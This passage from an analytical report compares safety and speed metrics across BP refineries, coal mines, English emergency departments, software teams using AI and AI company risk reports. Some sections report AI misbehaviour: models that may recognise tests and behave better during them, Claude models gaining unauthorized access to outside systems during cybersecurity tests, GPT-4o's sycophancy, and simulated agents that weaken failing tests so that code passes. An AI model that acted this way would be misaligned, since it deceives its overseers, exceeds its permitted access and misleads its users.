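Five years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators found that both companies had concentrated on injury rates and neglected the broader dangers of drilling, and one investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City (Insurance Journal, 2012).

In 2011, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, judging by the rate and potential severity of its incidents. It paid its executives bonuses based partly on those figures. After public criticism, the executives donated the safety portion of their bonuses to a fund for the families of the Deepwater Horizon victims.

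An injury rate can improve in a year with a disaster because it counts a death and a broken finger as one injury each. If a company has 100 injuries one year and 80 the next over the same hours worked, its rate falls by 20%, even if 11 of the 80 are deaths in a single explosion. O'Neill and colleagues describe a rule that cancels executives' bonuses after any death. That rule would have stopped the payments, but because it applies only after a death, it wouldn't have helped anyone spot the danger at the well beforehand.

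After the disaster, the Board suggested indicators tied more directly to the hazard, such as whether crews check safety-critical equipment on time and how they respond when they start to lose control of a well (EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*).

### AI tests that miss the hazard

The customer-service assistant might refuse 99% of abusive requests in testing. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't measure the risk of a leak, which depends on which databases the assistant can open and who checks what it sends. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that good test scores for a model are necessary but can't establish the safety of the whole system, which includes the people and other software around it.

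For example, US healthcare providers used a model to choose patients for extra care. The model estimated how sick patients were from the cost of their past care. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but didn't notice that their choice of measure was causing it.

A safeguard's test score can also be irrelevant because the safeguard is switched off. Anthropic uses filters to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Even a perfect test score for the filters would have given no reassurance about those conversations.

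Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The report also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the rating for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

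Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

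Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A safety rating is hardly evidence if a company would arrive at "low" whether the risk was low or high. Jurkovic and colleagues' own review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Models already scored so highly on them that the tests couldn't register much further improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

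### Accidents that nobody reports

A company may choose the right hazard to track and still count it inaccurately. Probst and Graso surveyed 212 copper miners in the southwestern United States for *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (2013). On average, the miners had 2.84 accidents each but reported only 0.49, or about one in six. Miners who felt more production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them.

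This pattern distorts a joint report more than ordinary undercounting does. If people always reported one accident in six, a manager could still see whether accidents were rising. But suppose a team reports 6 of its 10 near misses in a calm month, then 4 of 20 in a rushed month. The manager's dashboard would show that both speed and safety had improved in the rushed month, even though near misses had doubled.

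The survey can't prove that pressure causes underreporting, because the miners described both their accidents and the pressure themselves, and a miner who resents the company might remember more of each. But Texas City had similar problems. Its 2005 business plan warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Of eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system, BP investigated only two as safety incidents, and three weren't in any of its databases.

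A low count can also mean that nobody searched in the right place. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

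The count had risen from three to four although no new incident had occurred. A company that searched its records less carefully would have reported a lower count, so an incident count should come with a description of how many records the company searched and how. Even with that description, four incidents are hard to turn into a rate. All four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, so they weren't independent, as the formulas assume events to be.

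### Ticked boxes and rehearsed tests

A completed safety review can mean little, even though reviews seem easier to count than accidents. At Texas City, staff ticked off an analysis of where to put trailers near the vent stack without seriously analyzing the hazard. They ticked off overfilling the tower as something that couldn't credibly happen, and they marked steps in the start-up procedure as complete when nobody had carried them out. All of these entries would have raised the compliance figure on a dashboard.

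This can become surrogation, where people treat the paperwork as safety itself, but some reviewers can't do the job properly. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that human oversight can be merely nominal if an organization's reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge an AI system. If the manager gives one engineer an afternoon to approve ten reviews, the engineer will probably approve them all.

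Developers can also improve a model's test scores without making it safer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a related limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognizes a test might behave better during it.

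People can game speed figures too. A team can meet its launch date with half the planned features, or split one release into three to raise its count. But customers soon notice missing features, and anyone can check whether a product launched on a given date. It might take years to discover that a safety review checked nothing of substance.

### Whether a green figure gives license to go faster

If the compliance figure on the manager's dashboard turns green, she may feel entitled to move faster. That would be reasonable if the figure tracked the danger well. Rasmussen thought people could work close to a safety limit they could see. The worry, called the license effect, is that a good figure leads people to take more risk than it justifies.

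BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining told investigators that senior leaders had considered intervening further at the Texas City refinery but didn't because its injury rates had improved. The process safety expert Trevor Kletz, whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, saw the same complacency at other companies that had serious accidents despite low injury rates.

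While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem already had a good record in a military tanker, according to Kroll and colleagues. But the subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft in ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and two planes crashed.

However, BP's leaders also made risky decisions when the safety figures were bad. In late 2004, after a year with three deaths, they asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The refinery's leader objected and won back less than half of the money. BP's leaders might therefore have cut budgets even without a good injury rate, so the rate could have been more an excuse than a cause.

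Some evidence also suggests that tracking a compliance figure can protect safety work. BP removed the completion rate for process safety tasks from its bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the rate fell afterward. If the figure had mainly made people feel they could relax, removing it should have made them more careful. But the refinery was also under financial pressure then, and some of the tasks counted in the earlier 95% completion rate may have been done only for the record.

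The clearest examples in AI involve bad news. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026. This suggests that alarming safety information can lead companies to slow down, but it can't show how they would have responded to a reassuring figure.

How much freedom a good safety rating gives a company should depend on the reason for the rating. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't very capable, Anthropic couldn't safely treat the rating as permission to build more capable models faster. Each increase in capability would weaken the reason for the rating, and the company's methods might not detect the change.

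## What happened when mines and hospitals changed what they reported

Even a flawed safety figure may change what a company does if the right people see it. A US law passed in 2010 made it possible to test this by putting mining companies' safety records into their financial reports. Roughly the reverse happened in English hospitals, where staff were already trying to keep patients safe when the government set a time limit for emergency care in 2004. Researchers have used both policies to estimate how people respond to a new figure, although nobody designed either as an experiment.

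### Safety records in financial reports

An explosion at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners in April 2010. According to State of the Planet (2016), inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the previous 18 months. A senator from the state responded by adding a mine-safety provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law.

The provision covers mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They must list their mines' injuries and safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate notice whenever a mine receives an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach.

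Mines already had to report this information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which published it on its website. The law changed only where the figures appeared, so researchers could study the effect of placement by itself.

In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared the mines of 151 SEC-registered owners with mines whose owners weren't registered. Suppose injuries fell by 20% at the registered owners' mines and by 8% at the others. The 8% drop might come from something that affects all mines, such as better equipment or a weaker coal market. The registered owners' mines would then have about 13% fewer injuries than expected, because 0.80 divided by 0.92 is about 0.87.

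The 20% and 8% are made up, but the 13% is the actual estimate reported in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Safety citations fell by about 11% and labor productivity by 0.9%. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, notes that the researchers counted citations per inspection hour, so the drop in citations doesn't just reflect shorter inspections.

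This is good evidence against the idea that reporting safety next to output favors output. The financial reports had left out the safety records, so the study roughly compares a joint report with a schedule-only one. Adding the safety figures led companies to shift towards safety and give up a little output.

Some of the fall in injuries could be concealment, since mines report their own injuries and the copper miners in Probst and Graso's survey left most of their accidents unreported. But inspectors write the citations, and hiding injuries wouldn't slow mining. The explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine is harder to rule out as a cause. Comparing the two groups of mines removes its effect only if both groups reacted to it equally. Massey was publicly listed, so other listed companies may have felt more exposed than private ones.

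### Whether investors noticed

Christensen and colleagues think the law worked by making investors more aware of safety. After an imminent danger order, mutual funds' ownership of a company fell more than twice as much when the company had filed a notice with the SEC as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. The median stock-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in both places. An earlier draft of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated that disclosing an imminent danger order reduced a company's value by 0.39% on average.

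*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found that investors didn't react to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures. In most cases, they didn't even react measurably when a single miner died.

Both findings could be right, because Christensen and colleagues' evidence about investors comes mainly from the separate notices. Each notice concerns one event, and readers don't have to pick it out from a page of profit figures, as they would in a joint report. The law introduced the notices and the periodic disclosures together, so the study can't show how much of the improvement in safety came from each. If most of the improvement came from the notices, the company launching the customer-service assistant might gain more from alerting its board whenever a leak test fails than from adding a compliance percentage to a quarterly report.

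### Disclosure compared with fines

Enforcement had a larger effect than disclosure. The MINER Act of 2006 created a category of "flagrant" violations, with fines of up to $220,000 each. Li (2022), in *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, found that after a coal mine received a flagrant violation, its injuries fell by 20% and its productivity by 6%. The fall in injuries was about one and a half times the fall that followed disclosure, and the loss of productivity was more than six times as large.

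The comparison probably makes disclosure look more effective than it is. A mine that commits a flagrant violation may have problems that are expensive to fix, whereas the disclosure rule covers all of a registered owner's mines, including good ones. Inspectors are more likely to find a flagrant violation when a mine is at its worst, so injuries might have fallen somewhat anyway.

Percentages can also make disclosure look less costly than it was. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) reports that workers at the average US coal mine in its data put in about 125,000 hours a year, and its figures imply roughly one injury per mine per year. At such a mine, a 0.9% fall in productivity means about 1,100 extra hours a year to produce the same coal, or half a worker. A 13% fall in injuries prevents one injury about every eight years. Each avoided injury would therefore require about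 four years of one person's work, which is easier to justify for preventing a death than a sprain. The estimate is rough because registered owners' mines tend to be larger than average. For flagrant violations, Li calculates that the lost productivity was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

### Why listed companies' mines can still be more dangerous

Gilje and Wittry studied what happens to a coal mine when a listed company buys it or its owner goes public. They followed the same mines through these changes, which avoids comparing mines with different geology. Coal output per hour rose by 13.2%. Violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while those they considered highly likely to cause one didn't detectably increase. Violations rose mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains.

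Deaths also rose, by about four times their average rate. The size of this increase is uncertain because deaths are rare, at about one for every 45 years that a mine operates. But the pattern matches the prediction of Rasmussen's model, in which managers accept small risks that rarely cause harm.

The effects appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry argue that shareholders can't easily tell whether poor results come from low prices or bad management, so managers feel pressure to raise productivity. High prices can also create pressure. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* found that injuries at US metal mines rose with metal prices, because the production lost to time spent on safety is then worth more. When a mine received extra cash without a reason to produce more, its injury rate fell.

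Investors can therefore make a mine less safe by demanding profits, but they can also make it safer by reading its safety record. Disclosure could reduce injuries at listed companies' mines and still leave those mines more dangerous than they would be under private owners. Most of Gilje and Wittry's data also predates the disclosure law.

Woody objects that the law covers only registered companies. Christensen himself warns in *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that these companies may leave the riskiest mines to private or foreign owners. He sees little evidence that such owners do better on social issues. Gilje and Wittry's results make this less worrying for American coal mines, since the same mines had fewer violations under private owners, but they can't show what happens when a mine passes to a foreign owner.

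### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

England's target initially required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010.

Hospitals had strong reasons to meet the target. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, although it received only about $140 for treating an average emergency patient. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Computer systems warned doctors as patients approached the time limit, and most departments employed someone to track how long patients had been there.

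The multitask model gives reason to worry about a policy like this, because the policy rewards speed and leaves the quality of care to the staff's own motivation. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for two kinds of harm: effort substitution, in which staff neglect whatever the target doesn't measure, and gaming, in which staff make the waiting figures look better than they are. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals, they found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of either harm.

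A smaller study of 15 emergency departments over the same years also found no change in deaths in the department or in return visits within a week, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But these deaths are rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a moderate change in them.

### Estimating the effect on deaths

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, had much more data, covering 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no control group, because the four-hour target applied everywhere, and no systematic records of waits from before 2004. Instead they used a large spike in patients leaving just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times well away from four hours and used it to estimate how many patients would have left after each length of wait without the target.

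Comparing death rates on either side of the limit would be misleading, since patients who need a long stay are often sicker. The target also moves some of these patients into the group that leaves before four hours. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate they would expect in that group if the target changed when patients left but had no effect on their health:

$$m = \rho m_0 + (1-\rho)m_1$$

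Here $\rho$ is the share of the group who would have left before four hours anyway, $m_0$ is their expected death rate without the target, and $m_1$ is the expected rate for patients whom the target moved forward. Suppose $\rho$ is 80%, $m_0$ is 2.5% and $m_1$ is 4%. The group's expected death rate is then 2.8%. If 2.4% of the group actually die, the target has reduced the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14%.

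Those starting numbers are invented, but the fall in deaths within 30 days of about 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, is a real estimate. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, deaths within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. So most of the patients saved in the first month were probably still alive a year later.

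The method assumes that staff didn't choose healthier patients to move forward. The patients they moved were about the same age as the others and had slightly worse medical histories, so if anything the estimate is too low. The method also assumes that the target didn't harm patients who left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues found that staff shifted their attention from new arrivals to patients close to the limit, but only when the new arrivals were likely to stay longer than three hours.

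The estimate measures what the four-hour limit did in hospitals that had already changed their staffing and computer systems because of it, not the full effect of introducing the target in 2004.

### Why shorter waits saved lives

The target brought some patients' waits from over four hours to under four, shortening them by an average of 59 minutes. An hour matters for patients who are still undiagnosed, because they may not get the right treatment until they reach the right ward.

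The target did distort medical decisions, raising the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, and leading doctors to order slightly more tests. The extra admissions involved little additional treatment, so hospitals seem to have admitted some patients mainly to meet the four-hour limit. Kelman and Friedman may have missed this because they studied an earlier period, or because changes close to the limit are hard to see in figures for whole hospitals.

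The extra admissions might have saved lives too, so Gruber and colleagues compared different kinds of patients. Those with the most serious diagnoses had the largest reductions in waiting and in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions than other patients. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but saved about as many lives. Both patterns suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, prevented the deaths, though the researchers acknowledge in VoxEU that these comparisons don't prove it.

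Other research on delay fits this explanation. A study of more than five million patients in England found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours (Medical Xpress (2022)). In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) used such findings to argue against a plan to abolish the target. Two emergency consultants, Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson, had earlier defended the target as a simple measure that keeps patients moving through the whole urgent care system (Medical Xpress (2017)). Their argument suggests that the target pressured emergency doctors to hurry and the rest of the hospital to make room.

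### The hospital scandal at Mid Staffordshire

The same target had a much worse reputation at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust. Robert Francis led two inquiries into the trust's failures of care between 2005 and 2009, and the second made 290 recommendations, according to the Health Foundation's *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report*.

Civitas (2013) reported allegations that staff had sometimes treated patients in an order determined by the target rather than by the severity of their conditions. Staff also moved patients out of wards early and left them in areas without adequate equipment, and in some cases people falsified waiting times. Civitas linked other problems to understaffing after the trust made cuts.

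Politicians were arguing about the four-hour target before the second inquiry began. A minister told the House of Commons that it was "not a measure of outcome" (Parallel Parliament, *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Debate*, 2010). In the House of Lords, an opposition speaker complained that the government risked prejudging the inquiry by blaming targets (Parallel Parliament).

Gruber and colleagues' results show that a speed target can improve outcomes even though it doesn't measure them, but the minister was right that a patient can leave within four hours and still get terrible care. Mid Staffordshire came to public attention because its care was unusually bad, so it can't show what the target did at an average hospital. The target may also have done harm at some hospitals even if outcomes improved on average. A hospital with spare capacity can meet a time limit by finding beds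 sooner, while one without enough nurses may be able to meet it only by rushing patients or falsifying the figures.

### Whether an AI company would respond the same way

The mine study is about outsiders reading a report, whereas the manager's dashboard is internal. Investors could sell their shares when they saw a bad safety record, but a product manager who sees 94% compliance may have a bonus that depends on ignoring it. Publishing the figures might not help either. US government agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, but no share price falls when an entry looks bad. And if investors can overlook a miner's death, they could easily overlook a missed safety review, as participants in the scorecard experiments neglected unfamiliar measures.

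Mines and hospitals also faced penalties from people who didn't share their goals. Inspectors could cite a mine regardless of what its managers thought of the risk, and the government could fine a hospital. At many AI companies, the executives who receive the safety figure also want to launch, and they decide what happens if the figure is bad. Adding the figure to their report informs them but doesn't give them a new incentive to act on it.

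Mining injuries are also common enough for researchers to detect modest changes in them. By the same standards as the earlier calculation for AI deployments, detecting a 13% difference between two equally large groups of mines would take about 800 injuries in each group, and the US mining industry has that many. Anthropic found four serious incidents in its search of cybersecurity tests, and no statistical method could detect a 13% change in a number that small. An AI company could probably use this approach for frequent failures, such as wrong answers to customers, but not for rare disasters.

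The largest difference from the hospitals is that delaying the customer-service assistant does less harm. A patient with a serious infection gets sicker while waiting, so the hospital's speed metric partly measures safety. If the assistant launches a week late, customers wait a week longer for a convenience. Delay would do more harm if the product were a tool that helps doctors spot strokes, and its developer would have to weigh the patients it might help against those it might misdiagnose.

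Once an AI product is in use, though, delay can harm people, much as it can in an emergency department. When OpenAI found that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, every extra day before it withdrew the update exposed more people to it. A single speed figure in a joint report would hide the difference between fixing or withdrawing a faulty system quickly, which protects people, and launching a system quickly, which may not. The manager's dashboard should therefore show the time taken to withdraw a faulty version separately from the days to launch.

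## Speed and stability measured together in software teams using AI

Many software teams already have something close to a joint report. In 2013, researchers began surveying software teams about how fast they delivered changes and how often those changes went wrong. Their project became DORA, a research program that Google took over in 2018 and that has long urged teams to track speed and stability together. AI coding tools have since made it much easier to write code, so teams have more changes to check.

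### DORA's five metrics

Suppose the team behind the customer-service assistant starts using AI to write code. In the four weeks before, it made 20 deployments, meaning releases of new or changed software. Three failed and three were unplanned fixes. In the four weeks after, it made 40 deployments, of which five failed and ten were unplanned fixes. The table uses the definitions in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025):

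| Metric | What it measures | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes | 5 a week | 10 a week |
| Lead time | Time from committing code to releasing it | 3 days | 2 days |
| Recovery time | Time to recover from a failed deployment | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair | 15% | 12.5% |
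| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned fixes | 15% | 25% |

Every metric improved except the rework rate, but the number of failures rose from three to five. The change failure rate fell only because the team made twice as many deployments, a quarter of which were unplanned fixes. If the manager's dashboard showed only deployment frequency and change failure rate, she would think the team had become both faster and more reliable.

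In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) recommends also reporting the numbers of planned and failed deployments per week. By those measures, this team makes 76% more planned deployments and has 67% more failures, so the manager faces a trade-off.

DORA classes the first three metrics as throughput, its term for speed, and the last two as instability. Recovery time used to count as a stability metric. DORA moved it to throughput in 2024 because change failure rate didn't vary with the other metrics, according to Stephens (2025) in *DORA 2025*. DORA's throughput therefore combines launch speed with repair speed, which the manager's dashboard should keep separate.

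### The claim that good teams achieve both

DORA's early research suggested that teams could become more reliable by making smaller deployments far more often. For example, if each change has a 3% chance of causing a failure, a deployment of ten changes has a $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%, chance of failing, compared with 3% for a deployment of one change.

The code is no better in the second case. A hundred changes would cause about 2.6 failed deployments if released in batches of ten, and three if released separately. But when a single-change deployment fails, the team knows which change caused the failure and can quickly undo it.

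In its 2025 report, DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth". It sorted survey respondents into seven profiles, and two of these, covering about 40% of respondents, did well on both. This is good evidence that teams can be both fast and stable, but a manager with a deadline may still face a trade-off. A team with good automated tests will probably be faster and more stable than a team without them, but it could still get its next release out sooner by skipping the tests.

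DORA describes teams in its "high impact, low cadence" profile as having low throughput and high instability. They are therefore a poor example of moving too fast, although DORA also uses them as a warning about speed without stability.

### What changed as AI spread

DORA first formally studied AI's effects in its 2024 survey, which had about 3,000 respondents according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. Yet roughly three-quarters of respondents used AI at work and said it made them more productive. DORA suggested that AI might be leading people to release larger batches of changes.

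In June and July 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work. This time, higher AI adoption went with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. Of the ten outcomes studied, only individual effectiveness had a stronger link with AI adoption than instability did. DORA reported these results in standardized units instead of percentages, so the results don't show whether the instability problem had grown or shrunk since 2024.

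DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm where people used AI more. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. The test addressed the argument that failures matter less if AI helps teams fix them quickly.

DORA says in its summary that AI adoption "still increases delivery instability", but a survey taken at one time can't establish that AI is the cause. DORA adjusted for differences between respondents and their workplaces, but this might not account for an ambitious company that both adopts AI early and tolerates more failures. The survey also relies on people's own estimates, which can be wrong. In a METR experiment that DORA cites, developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

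The finding on instability is probably more trustworthy than the favorable findings. DORA's measure of AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it and how much they trust it. People who trust AI may well overstate its benefits, but that bias wouldn't explain why they report more failures.

### Where the 2026 figures come from

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) explains how to estimate the financial return on AI coding tools. Its evidence about AI and instability comes from DORA's 2025 survey. It also includes a sample calculation in which a company's change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after it adopts AI. InfoQ (2026) makes clear that this increase is an assumption. Survey respondents couldn't have reported it, because they chose from ranges and both figures fall in the 4% to 8% range.

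The sample company makes 50 deployments a year before adopting AI and 56 afterward. Each failure takes four hours to repair, and each hour of downtime costs $100,000. The annual cost of failures is therefore

$$50 \times 0.05 \times 4 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

before AI and

$$56 \times 0.06 \times 4 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1{,}344{,}000$$

with it. The extra $344,000 is what DORA calls an "instability tax". It hardly affects the decision, because the company also gains $11 million worth of developers' time. After all costs, it comes out about $3.3 million ahead in the first year, and its failure rate would have to reach about 20% to cancel that benefit.

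Putting speed and stability into one dollar figure makes them easy to compare, but this formula counts only downtime, so it would assign no cost to a change that leaked customer data while the assistant kept running.

DORA treats the rise in instability as temporary, part of a dip that companies should expect before AI pays off. That may be right, but AI use was associated with higher instability in both annual surveys, and the surveys didn't follow the same teams to see whether they recovered.

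A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), attributes two more alarming figures to DORA's 2026 report, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change submitted for review) and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These figures match those from Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers, and its percentages are changes from low to high AI adoption.

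The Faros figures are also hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%, the number of pull requests should have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that the rate at which developers merged pull requests rose by 16.2%. It presumably calculated these averages in different ways or from different groups of teams. Incidents may still have increased, but the 242.7% is not a reliable estimate of the effect of giving a typical team AI tools.

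Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* puts the company's own finding of 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests next to DORA's results, so readers could easily mistake it for a DORA finding.

Other vendors' data suggest a different problem, which is that faster coding isn't leading to faster delivery. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026, collected by the software-testing company CircleCI. Success rates on the main branch, the shared version of a team's code, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. But most teams weren't delivering any faster. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), based on 670 companies, found the same problem.

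CircleCI's results are compatible with DORA's and Faros's, because code can pass its tests and still fail once customers use it. But they suggest that pre-release checks had started to catch up with AI by late 2026. All three vendors sell products for managing software development, so they have a commercial interest in the problems they describe.

### A simulation of testing, review and recovery

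Alenezi used a computer simulation to examine why AI might make some teams faster and others only less stable. It follows code changes through writing, review, testing and release in teams of eight developers. A weak team has poor tests, few reviewers, large changes and infrequent releases, while a strong team has the opposite. These are the results when AI writes 75% of the changes:

| | Weak team, no AI | Weak team, AI code | Strong team, no AI | Strong team, AI code |
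|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned deployments per week | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| Lead time (hours) | 15.7 | 17.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Change failure rate | 23.5% | 31.4% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Failed deployments per week | 0.85 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Recovery time (hours) | 8.9 | 12.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The weak team's total deployments rose 44%, from 3.6 to 5.2 a week, but the whole increase came from unplanned fixes. On a dashboard of DORA metrics, some of the team's failures would look like extra speed.

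The strong team delivered new work faster, but its failures also doubled. Its failure rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about eight for the weak team, but the strong team's increase was proportionally larger. Whether good engineering protects a team from AI's side effects therefore depends partly on whether one measures the increase in percentage points or relative to the team's starting rate.

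When AI wrote all of the weak team's changes, its two reviewers couldn't keep up, and the average wait for review grew from 2.8 to 72 hours. Adding reviewers shortened lead times but barely reduced failures.

Alenezi simulated teams that used both AI-written code and AI agents that help with testing, releases and repairs. This combination gave the weak team 0.90 more failed deployments a week, and better tests and smaller changes each removed about a third of that increase. Good tools for releasing, monitoring and undoing changes kept AI from lengthening recovery time. They also lowered the share of deployments that failed, but mostly because deployments increased while the number of failures stayed similar.

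The agents could also make testing less reliable, because an agent can respond to a failed test by weakening the test until the code passes instead of repairing the code. Alenezi assumed that agents hid a defect this way 15% of the time. With agents but no AI-written code, the strong team's change failure rate stayed at about 1.8%, while its failed deployments rose from 0.31 to 0.41 a week. Strong teams were more exposed because their tests caught more defects that agents could then hide.

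Alenezi then varied the assumptions across 600 runs. Agents always lowered the strong team's failure rate when they hid fewer than 5% of defects, but did so in only 2.5% of runs when they hid 20% or more. A company that lets agents repair failed tests should therefore check what the agents changed, because a passing test could mean either that the code works or that the test no longer checks it.

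Alenezi's study is a simulation, and nobody has directly measured the AI effects built into it. It also assumes that developers who finish sooner immediately start new work. When Alenezi kept the number of changes fixed, AI-written code still raised the failure rate, by 6.1 percentage points for the weak team and 0.7 for the strong one. The simulation is most useful for showing how the metrics can be misleading, since that depends less on the exact numbers.

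It also shows why good field evidence is scarce. In simulated data covering a year, 12 teams were enough to detect AI's effect on deployment frequency, but detecting its effect on the failure rate took about 48. Testing whether failures increased less in stronger teams took nearly 400 teams. The most complete field study that Alenezi found covered one team and 42 changes. The team's failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7% with AI, but if the changes were split evenly between the periods with and without AI, failures fell roughly from three to two.

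### Stable software can still be unsafe

None of this research compares teams that see both speed and stability with teams that see only one. DORA's results compare people who use AI more with people who use it less, regardless of which metrics their managers see. Software companies have had DORA's metrics for over a decade, yet AI use was still associated with more instability. This is weak evidence that knowing both figures isn't enough to protect stability, since the instability might have been worse without the metrics.

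InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the surge in changes led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls, and then to change its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo faulty releases. Spotify responded to its speed figure by strengthening its protections, as supporters of joint reporting hope managers will. But one company's account can't show that a joint report caused the response, or that another company would react the same way.

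Even a perfect measure of stability would cover only part of AI safety. DORA counts a change as a failure if it degrades the service and someone has to repair it. GPT-4o kept answering questions after OpenAI's sycophantic update, so by this measure the update would probably have counted as a success until OpenAI withdrew it. It would then have counted as one failed deployment, the same as an update that broke a login page.

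Fast recovery also helps more with some failures than with others. If each failure took the repair time shown in the table, the invented team's customers had 12 hours of disruption before AI and 10 hours with it, which is a small improvement if the failures were ordinary outages. But if each failure leaked customer data, five leaks would probably be worse than three, even if the team fixed each one in half the time.

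## Deployment speed and compliance in US government AI

The US government runs two different reporting systems for AI. The Pentagon tracks how fast its leading AI projects move, and its published strategy doesn't require a safety metric alongside speed, so its system resembles a schedule-only report. Civilian agencies have a system more like a joint report, in which they publish lists of their AI uses and, for the riskiest ones, record whether staff carried out required safety steps.

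### The Pentagon's velocity metrics

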